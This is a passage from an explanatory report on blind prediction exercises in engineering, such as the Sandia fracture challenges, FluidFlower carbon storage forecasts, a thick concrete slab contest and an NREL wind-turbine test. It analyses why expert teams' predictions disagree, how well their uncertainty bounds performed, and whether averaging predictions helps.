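We can roughly compare the two effects for weak heating. In units of that step height, which was 4 m, the averages of the two families differed by 2.5. A difference of d between two groups' averages can add at most d²/4 to the overall variance (the square of the standard deviation), or about 1.6 here. The standard deviations that van Hooff and colleagues list for two-dimensional k-ε simulations imply a variance of about 5 within that family, and the k-ω results were more scattered. The choice of family therefore accounts for no more than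 about a quarter of the total variance. Much of the rest is probably workmanship, though some comes from differences between the versions of the model within each family.

Fifty-eight percent of the grids had not come from a grid-sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst refines the grid to see whether the answer changes. How a team modelled the air next to the walls also seemed to matter, but the organisers could not isolate its effect because it depended on the turbulence model. Some of the disagreement may have had a physical cause, because in similar heated rooms both simulations and experiments have settled into different flow patterns depending on how the flow started.

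Seven teams reported using published guidelines, software manuals or their own earlier validation work. Their results had a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 2.09 overall. The smaller spread might mean that guidelines help, or only that careful teams are more likely to use them and to say so. Other teams may have followed guidelines without reporting it.

The average of the k-ε results was the same with or without guidelines. The k-ω users who followed guidelines clustered more tightly around 12, close to the far wall. Experiments on similar unheated flows had measured attachment at 6.2 to 7.3, near the k-ε average. If the heated flow behaves similarly, the k-ω users who followed guidelines agreed more closely, but on a wrong answer.

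### Ignorance or workmanship?

The clearest evidence on workmanship comes from flows without turbulence. In the 19-team workshop, teams also simulated air moving so slowly that it flows in smooth layers. This required no turbulence model, and the equations have been known since the 19th century. Peng and colleagues think the flow probably has one correct answer. Yet three teams that simulated the same very slow flow in two dimensions with the same program put the attachment point at 0.75, 1.88 and 1.90 step heights, a difference too large for ignorance of physics to explain.

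Engineers have no generally accepted law for predicting when metal will tear. Two teams could choose different laws, apply them without error, and still disagree about when a sheet will crack. If they chose the same wrong law, they would agree and both be wrong. Ignorance of the physics can therefore cause either spread or bias, depending on whether teams make the same assumption.

The PANDA simulations fall somewhere in between. The equations of fluid flow are well established, but solving them in full for a large vessel over ten minutes would take too much computation. Teams have to approximate, and a good approximation depends on both theory and skill.

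Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes across these exercises. The closest evidence comes from the team in the 19-team workshop that used three programs. On the same grid, its answer changed slightly when it switched programs and much more when it switched turbulence models. Peng and colleagues suggest that differences between users may contribute most to the overall spread. Both could be true, because a single team keeps most of its habits from one simulation to the next, so its comparison would largely miss differences between users.

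Cross-checking should remove most of the plain mistakes. A second team would have noticed immediately that Team L's force was ten times too small. Boyce and colleagues recommend at least two independent teams when lives could depend on a prediction, and Peng and colleagues want analysts to repeat simulations the way scientists repeat experiments.

A second team's prediction is less likely to expose a mistake that many teams make. Six of the 14 titanium teams modeled the sheet as too stiff. If a client had picked two teams at random, the chance that both came from those six would have been 6/14 × 5/13, or about one in six. In that case, the client might have taken their similar results as confirmation.

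A simple test on a pin-loaded specimen would have been a better check, because it compares the model with a measurement instead of with another model. Sandia's organisers have proposed building such checks into future challenges. A team would have to predict the elastic stiffness correctly, then the permanent deformation, before moving on to the tearing. This should catch errors like the one with the pins early. But the PANDA open phase used a similar sequence, and several teams that did well on the simple steps still failed on the full test.

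## Did the teams know how uncertain they were?

The teams mostly did not know how uncertain they were. In the titanium round of the Sandia challenge, 12 of the 14 teams gave bounds for at least some of their force predictions, and more than half of those bounds missed the measured forces completely. In a study of carbon dioxide storage, nine research groups gave ranges that did not overlap with each other for most quantities.

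Disagreement among experts is less worrying if each of them admits to being unsure. Suppose one engineer predicts that a part will hold 20 kN and another predicts 24. If both allow for an error of 5 kN either way, the client can see that neither knows the answer well. If both allow for only 1 kN, at least one of them must be wrong, and the client can't tell which. Two ranges that don't overlap cannot both contain the result, so their coverage (the share of bounds that contain it) is at most one half. For k teams whose ranges are all separate from each other,

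coverage ≤ 1/k

A client can therefore sometimes detect overconfidence before anyone has run a test.

### The bounds on the titanium forces

Sandia let the titanium teams add a lower and an upper bound to each prediction but did not specify how likely the result should be to fall between them. The bounds typically allowed for variation of about 5 to 20%, and some allowed for only about 1%.

Boyce and colleagues compared them with the three forces that the laboratories could measure before the sheet cracked: those at openings of 1 and 2 mm, and the peak. With 14 teams and two speeds, this makes 84 predictions. By their count, 17 of the best estimates fell within the range of the tests. Teams had given bounds for 69 of the 84 predictions, and in 16 cases the best estimate was outside the test range but the bounds reached it. Boyce and colleagues concluded that the bounds had failed 77% of the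 time:

(69 − 16) / 69 = 77%

This figure is too high because the 53 supposed failures include predictions whose best estimate was inside the test range, and bounds around such an estimate also reach the range. The paper doesn't report how many of the 17 accurate estimates had bounds, but at least two did, since only 15 of the 84 predictions lacked bounds. The number of real failures is therefore between 36 (69 − 16 − 17) and 51 (69 − 16 − 2), or 52% to 74% of the 69 predictions with bounds.

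Boyce and colleagues list the individual values, which allow a more exact count. In a recount, 39 of the 69 bounds (57%) missed the test range completely, and only 14 best estimates were inside it, not 17. The original count may have included some near misses, since four other estimates were outside the range by less than 30 N.

Reaching the test range is a lenient standard, because bounds can touch one end of the range and still exclude most of the specimens' results. The table compares this standard with two stricter ones.

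| Standard | Bounds that met it, out of 69 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap the range of the tests at some point | 30 | 43% |
| Contain the average of the tests | 23 | 33% |
| Contain the whole range of the tests | 14 | 20% |

Nine pairs of bounds had no lower value, so these counts use the best estimate in its place. The counts also include one pair whose upper value is below its lower value, evidently a misprint.

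A team's bounds should contain the average result if they were meant to describe a typical specimen, and nearly the whole range of results if they were meant to cover any specimen. Sandia had not asked for bounds with a particular probability, so we can't say exactly how far the teams fell short. But few engineers would knowingly give a client bounds that exclude the average result two times out of three.

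The failures were concentrated in a few teams. All six bounds from Team E and all six from Team H reached the test range, but all 24 from Teams D, F, G and L missed it. A team whose model was too stiff tended to be wrong about every force, so the 69 bounds are closer to 12 independent pieces of evidence than to 69.

The width of a team's bounds was a poor guide to its accuracy. For the force at an opening of 1 mm, Team M set its bounds 100 N above and below its best estimate at both test speeds. At the fast speed, its estimate of 15,900 N matched the measured average. At the slow speed, it estimated 15,530 N, but no specimen needed more than 15,200 N, which was below its lower bound.

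Very wide bounds were not much use either. For the force at 2 mm in the fast test, Team B gave a best estimate of 20,202 N, only 28 N below the lowest measurement, but its bounds ran from 10,058 to 24,983 N. Boyce and colleagues point out that an engineer who relied on the lower bound might make a part much stronger than necessary.

### Wide bands in the wrong place

For the 3D-printed bar, Sandia defined the bounds more precisely. It invited teams to give 20th and 80th percentiles, meaning that a fifth of the specimens should fall below the lower value and a fifth above the upper one. According to Kramer and colleagues, 12 of the 21 teams gave bounds.

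Ten of the teams gave a lower and an upper bound for the force at each of four stages of stretching. Only 10 of these 40 bands contained the average specimen's force, although a band that correctly describes how specimens differ should contain it almost every time.

Of the 40 bands, 29 were wider than the band between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the measurements, so the bands did not miss because they were narrower than the scatter in the tests. Most teams overestimated how much the bars would differ from each other and underestimated how far off their predictions might be for all the bars together. Kramer and colleagues describe the widths in one place as generally close to the measured ones and in another as too large. The individual values support the second description, since only three of the 40 widths were within 10% of the measured width.

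The bands for local strain were too narrow, especially after the metal had begun to tear. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the teams did not allow for the rough, uneven surface of printed metal. A team could therefore overstate the scatter in one quantity and understate it in another.

More elaborate statistics did not reliably produce better bounds. Sandia reassigned the team letters each round, and in this round Team P used the most sophisticated method. It started from a range of plausible material parameters, used the calibration data to work out which values were most likely, and ran its model with many sets of values drawn from the resulting distribution. All four of its bands missed the measured average, partly because its inputs misaligned the metal's hardening with the printing direction. After the team corrected this mistake, one of the four bands contained the average. Team B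 simply assumed that its material parameters followed a bell curve, and three of its four bands contained the average.

The likely reason is that Team B had one of the best models. Kramer and colleagues conclude that good bounds depend on a good best estimate. This is discouraging for anyone who has to rely on a prediction, because bounds are most useful when the best estimate is wrong.

### Nine forecasts of carbon dioxide in wet sand

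The clearest evidence on what teams believed comes from carbon storage. Companies that inject carbon dioxide into rock need to know where it will go over centuries, but nobody has measurements for that long. Researchers at the University of Bergen therefore built FluidFlower, a thin upright rig about 3 m across, and filled it with layers of six kinds of sand. They soaked the sand with water, injected carbon dioxide gas for five hours, and tracked it for five days. *The FluidFlower International Benchmark Study* (Flemisch, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2023) compares five repetitions of this experiment with forecasts by nine research groups.

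The groups first worked alone for three months and submitted blind predictions. They then discussed each other's results for another three months, still without seeing the experiment's measurements, and submitted final forecasts. The published ranges come from this second stage, when each group already knew how much the others disagreed with it.

For each quantity, a group predicted the average of the repeated experiments by giving three values, P10, P50 and P90. The group judged that the average had a 10% chance of being below P10, a 50% chance of being below P50 and a 90% chance of being below P90, so the range from P10 to P90 should contain the result 80% of the time. Groups could choose these values by any method, from large sets of simulations to intuition.

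For most of the quantities, the groups' ranges did not overlap. If one group's whole range is higher than another's, the lower group has given at most a 10% chance to the values above its own P90, which include the higher group's entire range. Likewise, the higher group has given at most a 10% chance to the lower group's range. Flemisch and colleagues infer that the groups did not take each other's numbers seriously, even after months of discussion, and had high or even full confidence in their own.

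The measurements confirmed that the ranges were too narrow. Most groups predicted that the amount of free gas in the main storage area would peak later than it did, and the forecast ranges for the time of the peak overlapped little with the measured ones. The best estimates of the gas remaining there after three days ran from 0.5 to 2 g, out of about 8.5 g injected, and most were too high.

The pressure forecasts failed in a different way, because most groups expected almost no variation between repetitions. The groups' best estimates of the maximum pressure at two sensors were within 10 millibars of the measured average, but at each sensor the lowest P10 and the highest P90 were less than 40 millibars apart. Most groups had modelled the sand carefully but left out changes in air pressure, which affected the sensors directly. Air pressure in Bergen varies by more than 50 millibars over the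 winter, which the groups could have looked up.

The organisers asked when a measure of mixing between carbon dioxide and water would pass a certain threshold. Several groups gave a time at which their simulations were still well below the threshold, so they must have relied partly on judgement. Four of the six groups that answered said about four hours. The median answer was close to the later of two estimates that the experimenters derived from their photographs. This is only one quantity, but it suggests that experts' judgement is sometimes more accurate than their simulations.

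#### What the groups thought of their own ranges

According to FluidFlower's *International benchmark study*, a page describing the project's plans, the organisers wanted participants to express their confidence both quantitatively and qualitatively. Questionnaires then tracked how confident each group was in its own forecasts and in those of the other groups.

*Experimentally assessing the uncertainty of forecasts of geological carbon storage* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants recognised that the ranges, including their own, were too narrow. Their comments showed that they knew how hard it is to judge uncertainty in such a complicated system, but they did not realise how badly the ranges would perform.

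So the groups partly knew how uncertain they were. They submitted ranges they considered too narrow and expressed their doubts in their comments instead. One plausible reason is that a group can defend a range its simulations produced, whereas doubling that range because something may be missing looks arbitrary. A decision-maker who receives only the numbers won't learn about the doubts.

Nordbotten and colleagues also found that the forecasts were not biased for or against carbon storage as a technology, so the groups' overconfidence did not come from wanting storage to look safe. Overconfidence is also found outside engineering. In psychological experiments, people's 90% ranges have contained the right answer as little as half the time.

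### Why varying the inputs is not enough

The most common way to produce bounds was to vary the numbers in a model and see how much the answer moved. This measures only part of the uncertainty. Write the result of a test as

result = m(θ) + δ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the stiffness of the metal, and m(θ) is the model's prediction for those values. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain even with the best parameters, because the model is wrong or incomplete. A team that tries a hundred values of θ learns how much m(θ) varies but nothing about δ.

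When the two sources of error are independent, their variances add:

total variance = variance due to θ + variance due to δ

Suppose uncertain parameters contribute a standard deviation of 2% and errors in the model contribute 10%. The total is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2%. A team that varies only the parameters will report 2%, about a fifth of the true figure. Collecting more calibration data may reduce the 2% without reducing the 10%, in which case the team will report a smaller uncertainty even though its predictions are hardly more accurate.

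Team H's predictions in the printed-bar challenge show how much the bounds depend on what a team chooses to vary. The team varied the strain at which the metal breaks, which has no effect until the metal starts to fail. Its upper and lower bounds were therefore both 7,982 N when the bar had stretched by 0.25 mm, while the measured average was 7,884 N. After 1 mm of stretching, when the metal was tearing, the same method gave bounds of 4,043 and 8,707 N.

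In the titanium round, most teams varied material parameters, and several also varied how the machine held the sheet. Only two teams varied the sheet's dimensions, although small differences in dimensions had probably decided the crack path in the previous round. Two others, G and N, considered different versions of the material law. Five of Team N's six bounds reached the test range, but none of Team G's did. Trying a second law helps only if one of the laws is roughly right and nothing else in the model is badly wrong.

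Mistakes also belong in δ. Team L predicted forces about ten times too small, but put a margin of only about 6% either way on its peak force in the slow titanium test. No reasonable change to the material parameters would have widened the bounds enough to include the true force.

Even an incomplete uncertainty analysis takes a lot of work, since every change to a parameter requires another simulation. Boyce and colleagues note that some teams had used such fine elements that they could not repeat the calculation enough times to estimate their uncertainty. A team with limited time therefore has to choose between making its best estimate more detailed and finding out how uncertain that estimate is. Fifteen of the 84 force predictions for titanium had no bounds, presumably because the teams had run out of time.

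#### Using past errors to set the bounds

A team cannot observe δ for a test that nobody has run, but it can check how wrong its model was on earlier tests. In GEMIX, the NEA's blind benchmark on the mixing of two streams of slightly different density, every team had to put uncertainty bands around its predictions of velocity, turbulence and concentration. The organisers supplied three open cases, with known results, because some methods for calculating the bands need them. A team could measure its model's errors on those cases and use them to estimate the error in the blind one.

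The NEA's summary of GEMIX doesn't include how often the bands contained the measurements, so we can't tell from it whether this approach worked. The rod-bundle tests described earlier offer some indirect support. Users of the TRACE program predicted cooling too late in a calibration test, and did so again in a similar blind test, where the error was up to twice as large. Bounds based on the calibration error would still have been too narrow in some cases, but they would have warned a client that the blind predictions might also be late.

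This approach assumes that the model will be about as wrong in the new case as it was in the old ones. In GEMIX, the densities of the two streams differed by only 1%. The NEA notes that the difference is much larger in a pressurised thermal shock, when cold water suddenly cools a hot reactor vessel under pressure. Errors measured in GEMIX may therefore be a poor guide to errors in predicting a thermal shock.

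Organisers could also give teams a stronger reason to state honest bounds. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (2026) proposes underground storage benchmarks that would score the bounds as well as the best estimates. In one, teams would forecast how much hydrogen a store can deliver over repeated cycles of filling and emptying, and would be scored partly on coverage in each cycle. In another, they would forecast the fastest safe rate of injection, and would lose points if their rate broke the pressure limit or was needlessly cautious. The penalty for caution matters because a team scored on coverage alone could get full marks by making its bounds enormous.

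## Does agreement in familiar conditions carry over to unfamiliar ones?

Agreement in familiar conditions often does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In the third Sandia challenge, 21 teams predicted the force on a 3D-printed steel bar at four stages of the same test. The coefficient of variation of their predictions was 5% while the bar was only stretching and 67% once the metal was tearing. Two national design codes give nearly the same strength for thin concrete slabs, but their results differ by a factor of more than two and a half for a slab 4 m thick. Experts can also disagree widely in familiar conditions. In one wind-tunnel test, the highest prediction of a turbine's power was seven times the lowest even in smooth airflow, which was meant to be the easy case.

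### One bar at four stages

Most comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar conditions are hard to interpret because the teams, specimens and questions all change at once. For the printed bar, only the amount of stretching changed. At 0.25 and 0.50 mm, the steel was deforming, but no crack had reached the surface. The force peaked at 0.67 mm on average. By 0.75 mm, ten of the 19 bars had a visible crack, and by 1.00 mm all of them did. The bars had therefore entered a new regime, a range of conditions in which different mechanisms govern the outcome.

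Kramer and colleagues published every team's best estimate of the force at each stage. The spread in this table is calculated from those estimates, using only the original blind predictions. One team gave no values for the last two stages.

| Stretch | Average measured force | Coefficient of variation of tests | Standard deviation of predictions | Coefficient of variation of predictions | Predictions within 10% of the measured average |
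|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.88 kN | 0.8% | 0.43 kN | 5% | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.16 kN | 0.7% | 0.94 kN | 12% | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.20 kN | 1.1% | 2.29 kN | 33% | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.54 kN | 8.9% | 2.85 kN | 67% | 1 of 20 |

The teams' force predictions for this bar broadly agreed at 0.25 mm, but at 1.00 mm they ranged from 0.03 to 8.96 kN. Some teams expected the bar to have broken in two by then, while others expected it to still be carrying more than its average force at 0.50 mm.

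Early accuracy was a poor guide to later accuracy. Team N was within 1% of the measured force at both of the first two stages, and only one other team was that close at 0.50 mm. At 1.00 mm, Team N predicted a force of 26 N, but the real bars carried about 6,500 N. Team E, the only team within 10% at the last stage, had been 12% too low at 0.75 mm. Teams B and Q stayed close throughout, so early accuracy had some value, but nobody could have picked them out from their first two predictions.

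The rise in the coefficient of variation from 5% to 67% somewhat exaggerates the increase in spread, because the average prediction also fell, from 8.0 to 4.3 kN. The standard deviation rose almost sevenfold. At 0.50 mm, leaving out one outlier, Team L, reduces the coefficient from 12% to 7%.

The bars also behaved less consistently once they were tearing. The spread of the predictions was about seven times the experimental scatter at 0.25 mm, 16 times at 0.50 mm and 30 times at 0.75 mm. It was only about seven times the scatter at 1.00 mm, where the bars' behaviour was much less repeatable. The predictions failed most clearly at 0.75 mm, where they varied widely even though the bars still behaved almost identically.

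### Why models fitted to the same data diverge

Sandia's calibration data thoroughly covered how this steel stretches. Nearly all the teams fitted their models to the same tensile tests, on bars the supplier had printed in the same batch as the challenge specimens. Any model that reproduced those tests had roughly the right stiffness and hardening, and the force on the challenge bar depended on little else until the bar began to tear.

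After that, the force depended on each team's rule for how damage grows, which the data constrained much less. As in 2012, the calibration bars broke at different amounts of stretching, so even teams with the same rule could justify different settings. Kramer and colleagues also point out that some rules needed tests under other combinations of tension and shear, which the packet did not include. The lack of such tests probably also hurt the teams in the fourth challenge.

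A simple formula describes what happens. Let m(x, θ) be a model's prediction in conditions x, where θ is a parameter that teams set differently, with a standard deviation of s. If the differences are small,

spread at x ≈ |∂m/∂θ| × s

The derivative ∂m/∂θ measures how much the prediction changes when θ changes. If it is close to zero in the calibration tests, the teams cannot use those tests to find the right value of θ, but their predictions for similar conditions agree anyway because θ hardly affects them. In new conditions the derivative may be large, and the teams' different values of θ would then produce different predictions.

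In *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, for example, Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023) simulated a concrete beam 3.56 m deep that the University of California, Berkeley, had loaded until it failed. They used three sets of material properties with the same compressive strength (resistance to being squeezed), which is the property engineers most often specify. The tensile strengths (resistance to being pulled apart) were 1.34, 1.87 and 2.25 MPa, and the simulated beam failed at 511, 673 and 884 kN respectively. A team that knew only the compressive strength would have had no reason to prefer one of these results to the others.

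For the printed bar, as for the notched plate in 2012, a nearly flat force curve hid early errors. Between 0.25 and 0.50 mm of stretching, the measured force rose by only about 0.3 kN, so a simulation that ran 0.1 mm ahead of the real bar would have been off by roughly 0.1 kN. After 1.00 mm, the force fell by about 15 kN per millimetre, and the same 0.1 mm lead would have meant an error of about 1.5 kN. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the amount of stretching at which the force peaks would have been a better test of the models than the peak force.

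### A slab thicker than nearly all the tests

Engineers can also face unfamiliar conditions when they build something familiar at a larger size. Skyscrapers often stand on concrete slabs several metres thick, but laboratories have tested very few specimens of that size. A slab fails in shear when a diagonal crack opens and the concrete on either side slides along it. The University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance* notes that this can happen with little or no warning, as when the De la Concorde overpass in Quebec collapsed in 2006.

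Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, describe a test of a specimen representing a strip of a slab 4 m thick. It was 250 mm wide, spanned 19 m and weighed 48 tonnes. The part of the span with no vertical steel bars to hold a diagonal crack together failed under a jack load of 685 kN. Before the test, the Toronto researchers invited academics and practising engineers to predict the result and received 66 entries. Half were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

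Only 4% of earlier shear tests had used members more than 1 m deep, measured from the top to the main steel bars. The shear formula in the 2014 American design code was essentially the one adopted in 1963, which was based on specimens with an average depth of 340 mm. It did not account for the size effect, in which deeper members tend to fail at a lower shear stress.

The effect arises because thicker slabs have wider cracks. The faces of a crack are rough, with stones sticking out of them, so they lock together and resist sliding. As the crack widens, they lose their grip. Collins and colleagues use this formula for the stress that a crack can carry:

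v = 0.18√f / [0.31 + 24w / (a + 16)]

Here v is the shear stress and f the compressive strength of the concrete, both in MPa, while w is the width of the crack and a the size of the largest stones, both in millimetres. In the thick strip, f was 43.2 and a was 14. A crack 0.2 mm wide could carry about 2.5 MPa, but one 3.3 mm wide only 0.4 MPa, roughly the stress on the strip where it failed. A companion specimen 300 mm thick had cracks no wider than 0.2 mm shortly before it broke. Tests on small specimens of similar depth therefore provide little information about how strength declines with depth.

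The contest figures cover only the thick strip, so they can't show whether the entrants would have agreed more about a thinner one. The design codes' predictions can be compared across thicknesses. The Canadian code includes the size effect. The table compares both codes with tests from the Toronto laboratory, using percentages calculated from the ratios that Collins and colleagues list for six specimens without shear reinforcement.

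| Depth to the main steel bars | Canadian code, predicted strength as a share of measured | American code, predicted strength as a share of measured |
|---|---|---|
| 110 mm | 85% | 83% |
| 225 mm | 89% | 93% |
| 450 mm | 84% | 103% |
| 925 mm | 94% | 147% |
| 1,890 mm | 102% | 213% |
| 3,840 mm | 99% | 263% |

These percentages refer to the total shear force, part of which comes from the slab's own weight. For the load from the jack alone, the American code predicted 2,615 kN, almost four times the real figure. For the shallowest specimens, the two codes gave nearly the same answer, so tests at that scale could not have shown which would work for a deep slab. The major codes also give nearly identical answers for the strength of the same slabs in bending, so thickness caused trouble only for shear strength, which depended on something the small tests hadn't measured.

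Both codes predate the thick-slab test, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit it. But the comparison isn't entirely neutral, since the Canadian code rests on a theory that Collins helped develop.

#### Was the contest a lottery?

Xu and colleagues think that contests like this one reveal very little about predictive skill. They analysed a similar contest at Berkeley, which had 59 participants and a winning error of 2.7%, and argue that their conclusions also apply to Toronto. The organisers gave the required compressive strength but not the tensile strength or the energy needed to extend a crack. Without these, they write, such a contest is "in essence, a lottery". Their best estimate is that any one entrant had a 0.9% chance of coming as close as the winner. If the 59 entries were independent, there was about a 41% chance that at least one would come that close, so the winner could easily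 have been lucky.

This is a strong objection to treating the winner's method as proven, but it explains the errors in Toronto less well. The Canadian formula does not need the missing properties either, and it came within about 20% of the measured strength for all 15 of the laboratory's specimens without shear reinforcement. That accuracy is hard to attribute to luck, though the specimens may have been easier to predict because they all came from one laboratory and one concrete supplier. Xu and colleagues are also defending a fracture mechanics approach that needs the properties the organisers left out.

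### The chance that a tank will fail

Sometimes a client wants to know how likely a structure is to fail rather than the load at which it will fail. Sandia posed a problem of this kind in its 2014 Verification and Validation Challenge. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations describe reality. The organisers supplied data, models and a safety requirement to see how participants would use them to support a decision (Hu and Orient, 2016, *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem Statement*).

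In the fictional case, a company stores a "Mystery Liquid" in pressurised tanks, and one tank has exceeded a safety limit in a routine test. Participants had results from tests on the metal, the liquid and whole tanks, mostly in simpler conditions than those they were asked about. They had to estimate the probability of failure at the maximum load and advise the company whether to replace its tanks.

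Hu reports in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* that the seven responses gave probabilities that "varied by orders of magnitude". Some participants recommended replacing the tanks, some recommended keeping them, and some made no decision. The teams had all received the same models and code, so their disagreement must have come largely from how they used the data and allowed for uncertainty. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* compares five of the responses, and one of its central themes is how differently the teams used the data and models.

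Small probabilities are very sensitive to such choices. Suppose two teams agree that the tanks can bear, on average, 30 units more pressure than they need to. One team thinks this margin has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the other thinks it is 7.5. If the margin follows a bell curve, the first team will calculate a failure probability of about 0.13% and the second about 0.003%. The first probability is more than 40 times the second, even though the teams agree on the average margin and their standard deviations differ by only a quarter.

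The tank challenge is weaker evidence than the printed bar. There was no real tank to test, so nobody can say which team was closest. The organisers also did not ask teams for a comparable probability in well-tested conditions. Much of the disagreement might have appeared in those conditions too, because rare failures are hard to estimate from a few tests.

### When experts disagree in familiar conditions

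The wind-turbine comparison fits the pattern much less well. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a turbine 10 m across in a NASA wind tunnel built for full-size aircraft. The tunnel eliminated the gusts and changes in wind direction that make outdoor tests hard to interpret, and pressure readings taken a week apart were almost identical. Thirty experts from 18 organisations then made blind predictions using 19 modelling tools (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001, *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*).

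The important change in conditions for a turbine is stall. At low wind speeds, air flows smoothly along the blades. At higher speeds, it meets them at a steeper angle and breaks away from the surface, which makes the forces much harder to calculate. In this test, no part of the blade stalled at 7 m/s, but most of it did at 20 m/s.

| Quantity | Predictions without stall, as a share of measured | Predictions in stall, as a share of measured |
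|---|---|---|
| Power | 25 to 175% | 30 to 275% |
| Force bending the blade | 85 to 150% | 60 to 125% |

The power predictions spread further apart in stall, but they were already very far apart before it. The range of bending predictions was equally wide in both regimes and only shifted downwards in stall. Simms and colleagues give slightly different limits for individual wind speeds, but the overall pattern is much the same. A range depends only on the two most extreme entries, so the typical disagreement may have grown more than the ranges in the table did. In the plots, the scatter among predictions tended to increase with wind speed.

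The participants were surprised to disagree so much in smooth flow. They suspected the cause was the data on how the blade's cross-section behaves. Laboratories had measured this on a stationary section in a wind tunnel, with air flowing across it in two dimensions. A rotating blade has a tip and a hub, and air also moves along its length. Each modeller had to choose among several sets of measurements and decide how to correct them. Even the easy case therefore required extrapolation, which the modellers were all used to doing but did in different ways.

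One tool did well both with and without stall. It solved the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions and needed days of computing for each case. Its success is limited evidence that a model with more physics is safer to use in unfamiliar conditions, because it could handle only the simplest arrangement, with the turbine facing directly into the wind, and its user said that it had given poor results for some other blade shapes.

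Several exercises described earlier also go against the pattern. In the titanium challenge, the slow-test predictions were further apart when the first slot had opened by 1 mm than at the peak force, because teams had modelled the loading pins differently. In the flooding tests on hot rods, teams predicted the cooling time better at a pressure outside the calibration range than in a test where they could interpolate. For the printed bar, the predictions of surface strain were best around the peak force and tended to be too high before it and too low after it.

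Agreement depends on whether the calibration data leave open something that affects the answer. Unfamiliar conditions often introduce such a gap, as happened when the bar started to tear. For the titanium pins and the turbine blades, the gap was there from the start. Changing the water pressure in the rod bundle apparently introduced nothing important that the earlier tests had missed.

Teams can also agree in unfamiliar conditions and all be wrong, as would have happened in Toronto if every entrant had correctly applied the 2014 American code.

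### Could the teams have known in advance?

Engineers could easily have found a warning about the thick slab. The strip was 4 m thick, the largest earlier specimen was 3 m, and very few exceeded 1 m. Researchers had been publishing evidence of the size effect since the 1960s, and the designers of a 73-storey tower in Los Angeles had allowed for it in a foundation 5.4 m thick. An engineer who compared the American and Canadian codes before the contest would have seen them diverge, but could not have told from that alone which was right. The American code added a size effect in 2019 and now predicts 394 kN for the strip, which is safe but more than 40% too low.

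Checking whether a new case lies outside the range of earlier tests is therefore useful, but it produces false alarms, as it would have for the pressure in the rod-bundle test. An engineer needs a theory of what is happening inside the material, or at least a few tests in the new range, to know which departures from the earlier range matter.

The teams working on the printed bar recognised that their uncertainty would grow. Among the ten that gave bounds at every stage, the median gap between the upper and lower bounds grew from about 0.25 kN at 0.25 mm to about 2 kN at 1.00 mm. Even so, only three of the ten teams' bounds contained the average measured force at 1.00 mm, compared with four at 0.25 mm.

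One reason is that a team has to use its own model to work out when the new regime begins. Team S predicted that the bar would carry 7.75 kN at 1.00 mm, but the measured average was 6.54 kN. Its bounds were only 17 N apart, closer than at 0.25 mm. In its simulation the bar had apparently hardly begun to tear, so varying the material's properties made almost no difference. A model that puts the start of tearing too late will give falsely narrow bounds when the real metal has already become unpredictable.

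Wind-turbine modellers were in a better position, because they had learned from years of outdoor tests where their tools were weak. Simms and colleagues say that experts generally knew about these problems and tended to avoid simulating the conditions that caused them, such as gusts and sudden changes of wind direction. But those conditions often produce the largest loads, so a designer can't ignore them. One European participant noted that the industry was moving away from turbines that rely on stall to limit their power, because their loads were so hard to predict, and towards turbines that turn their blades instead.

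## Do averaging, finer models or repeated rounds help?

Averaging many teams' predictions cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. For the 3D-printed steel bars in the third Sandia challenge, the average predicted load after 1.00 mm of stretching was 4.3 kN. The bars carried 6.5 kN, and the average's error was about as large as a typical team's. Finer models did not reliably improve predictions either. Sandia's organisers reported progress from the first round to the third, but large errors returned in the fourth. The clearest progress in a long-running blind series came in a contest to predict protein shapes, where accuracy jumped when a new method was introduced.

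### What averaging removes

The formula that split the squared error of the steel-bracket predictions into bias and spread also shows what averaging can achieve. Rearranged, it becomes

(P − T)² = Σ(pᵢ − T)² / n − Σ(pᵢ − P)² / n

The left side is the squared error of the average prediction. It equals the teams' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. A variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average prediction cannot exceed the teams' average squared error. The more the teams disagree, the more a client reduces the expected squared error by averaging their predictions instead of picking one at random.

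Shared errors survive because all the teams err in the same direction and nothing cancels. Suppose each team's error is a common bias b plus an independent error of its own with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n teams is then

b² + σ² / n

Averaging more teams' predictions reduces only their individual errors, not the bias they share. If the bias and the individual errors are both 10%, a single team will typically be off by about 14%, the average of ten teams by 10.5%, and the average of a thousand teams by 10%.

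The table applies this to the printed bar. Its figures are calculated from the individual forces that Kramer and colleagues list, using only the original blind predictions. The last column gives the median team's error; half the teams were closer than this and half were further off.

| Stretch | Measured force | Average prediction | Error of the average | Error of the median team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
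| 0.25 mm | 7.88 kN | 7.98 kN | 0.09 kN | 0.14 kN |
| 0.50 mm | 8.16 kN | 8.03 kN | 0.13 kN | 0.23 kN |
| 0.75 mm | 8.20 kN | 6.87 kN | 1.33 kN | 0.74 kN |
| 1.00 mm | 6.54 kN | 4.28 kN | 2.26 kN | 2.34 kN |

At 1.00 mm, the teams' average squared error was 12.8 kN², made up of a squared bias of 5.1 and a variance of 7.7. Averaging the predictions removed the variance, which was 60% of the squared error, but nearly half of the total squared error came from three teams that expected the bar to carry almost nothing by then. The average prediction was hardly any better than the median team's, and nine of the 20 teams came closer than the average did.

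By that standard, averaging reduced accuracy at 0.75 mm. A few predictions were so low that they pulled the average further from the measured force than 14 of the 20 teams' predictions were. The median is less affected by outliers, and using it would have cut the error to 0.71 kN. It would have helped less at 1.00 mm, where the median was still 1.9 kN too low because 15 of the 20 teams had underestimated the force.

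Recruiting more teams would not have solved this. Another 20 teams with the same habits as the first 20 could have been expected to reduce the error of the average at 1.00 mm only from 2.26 to about 2.21 kN.

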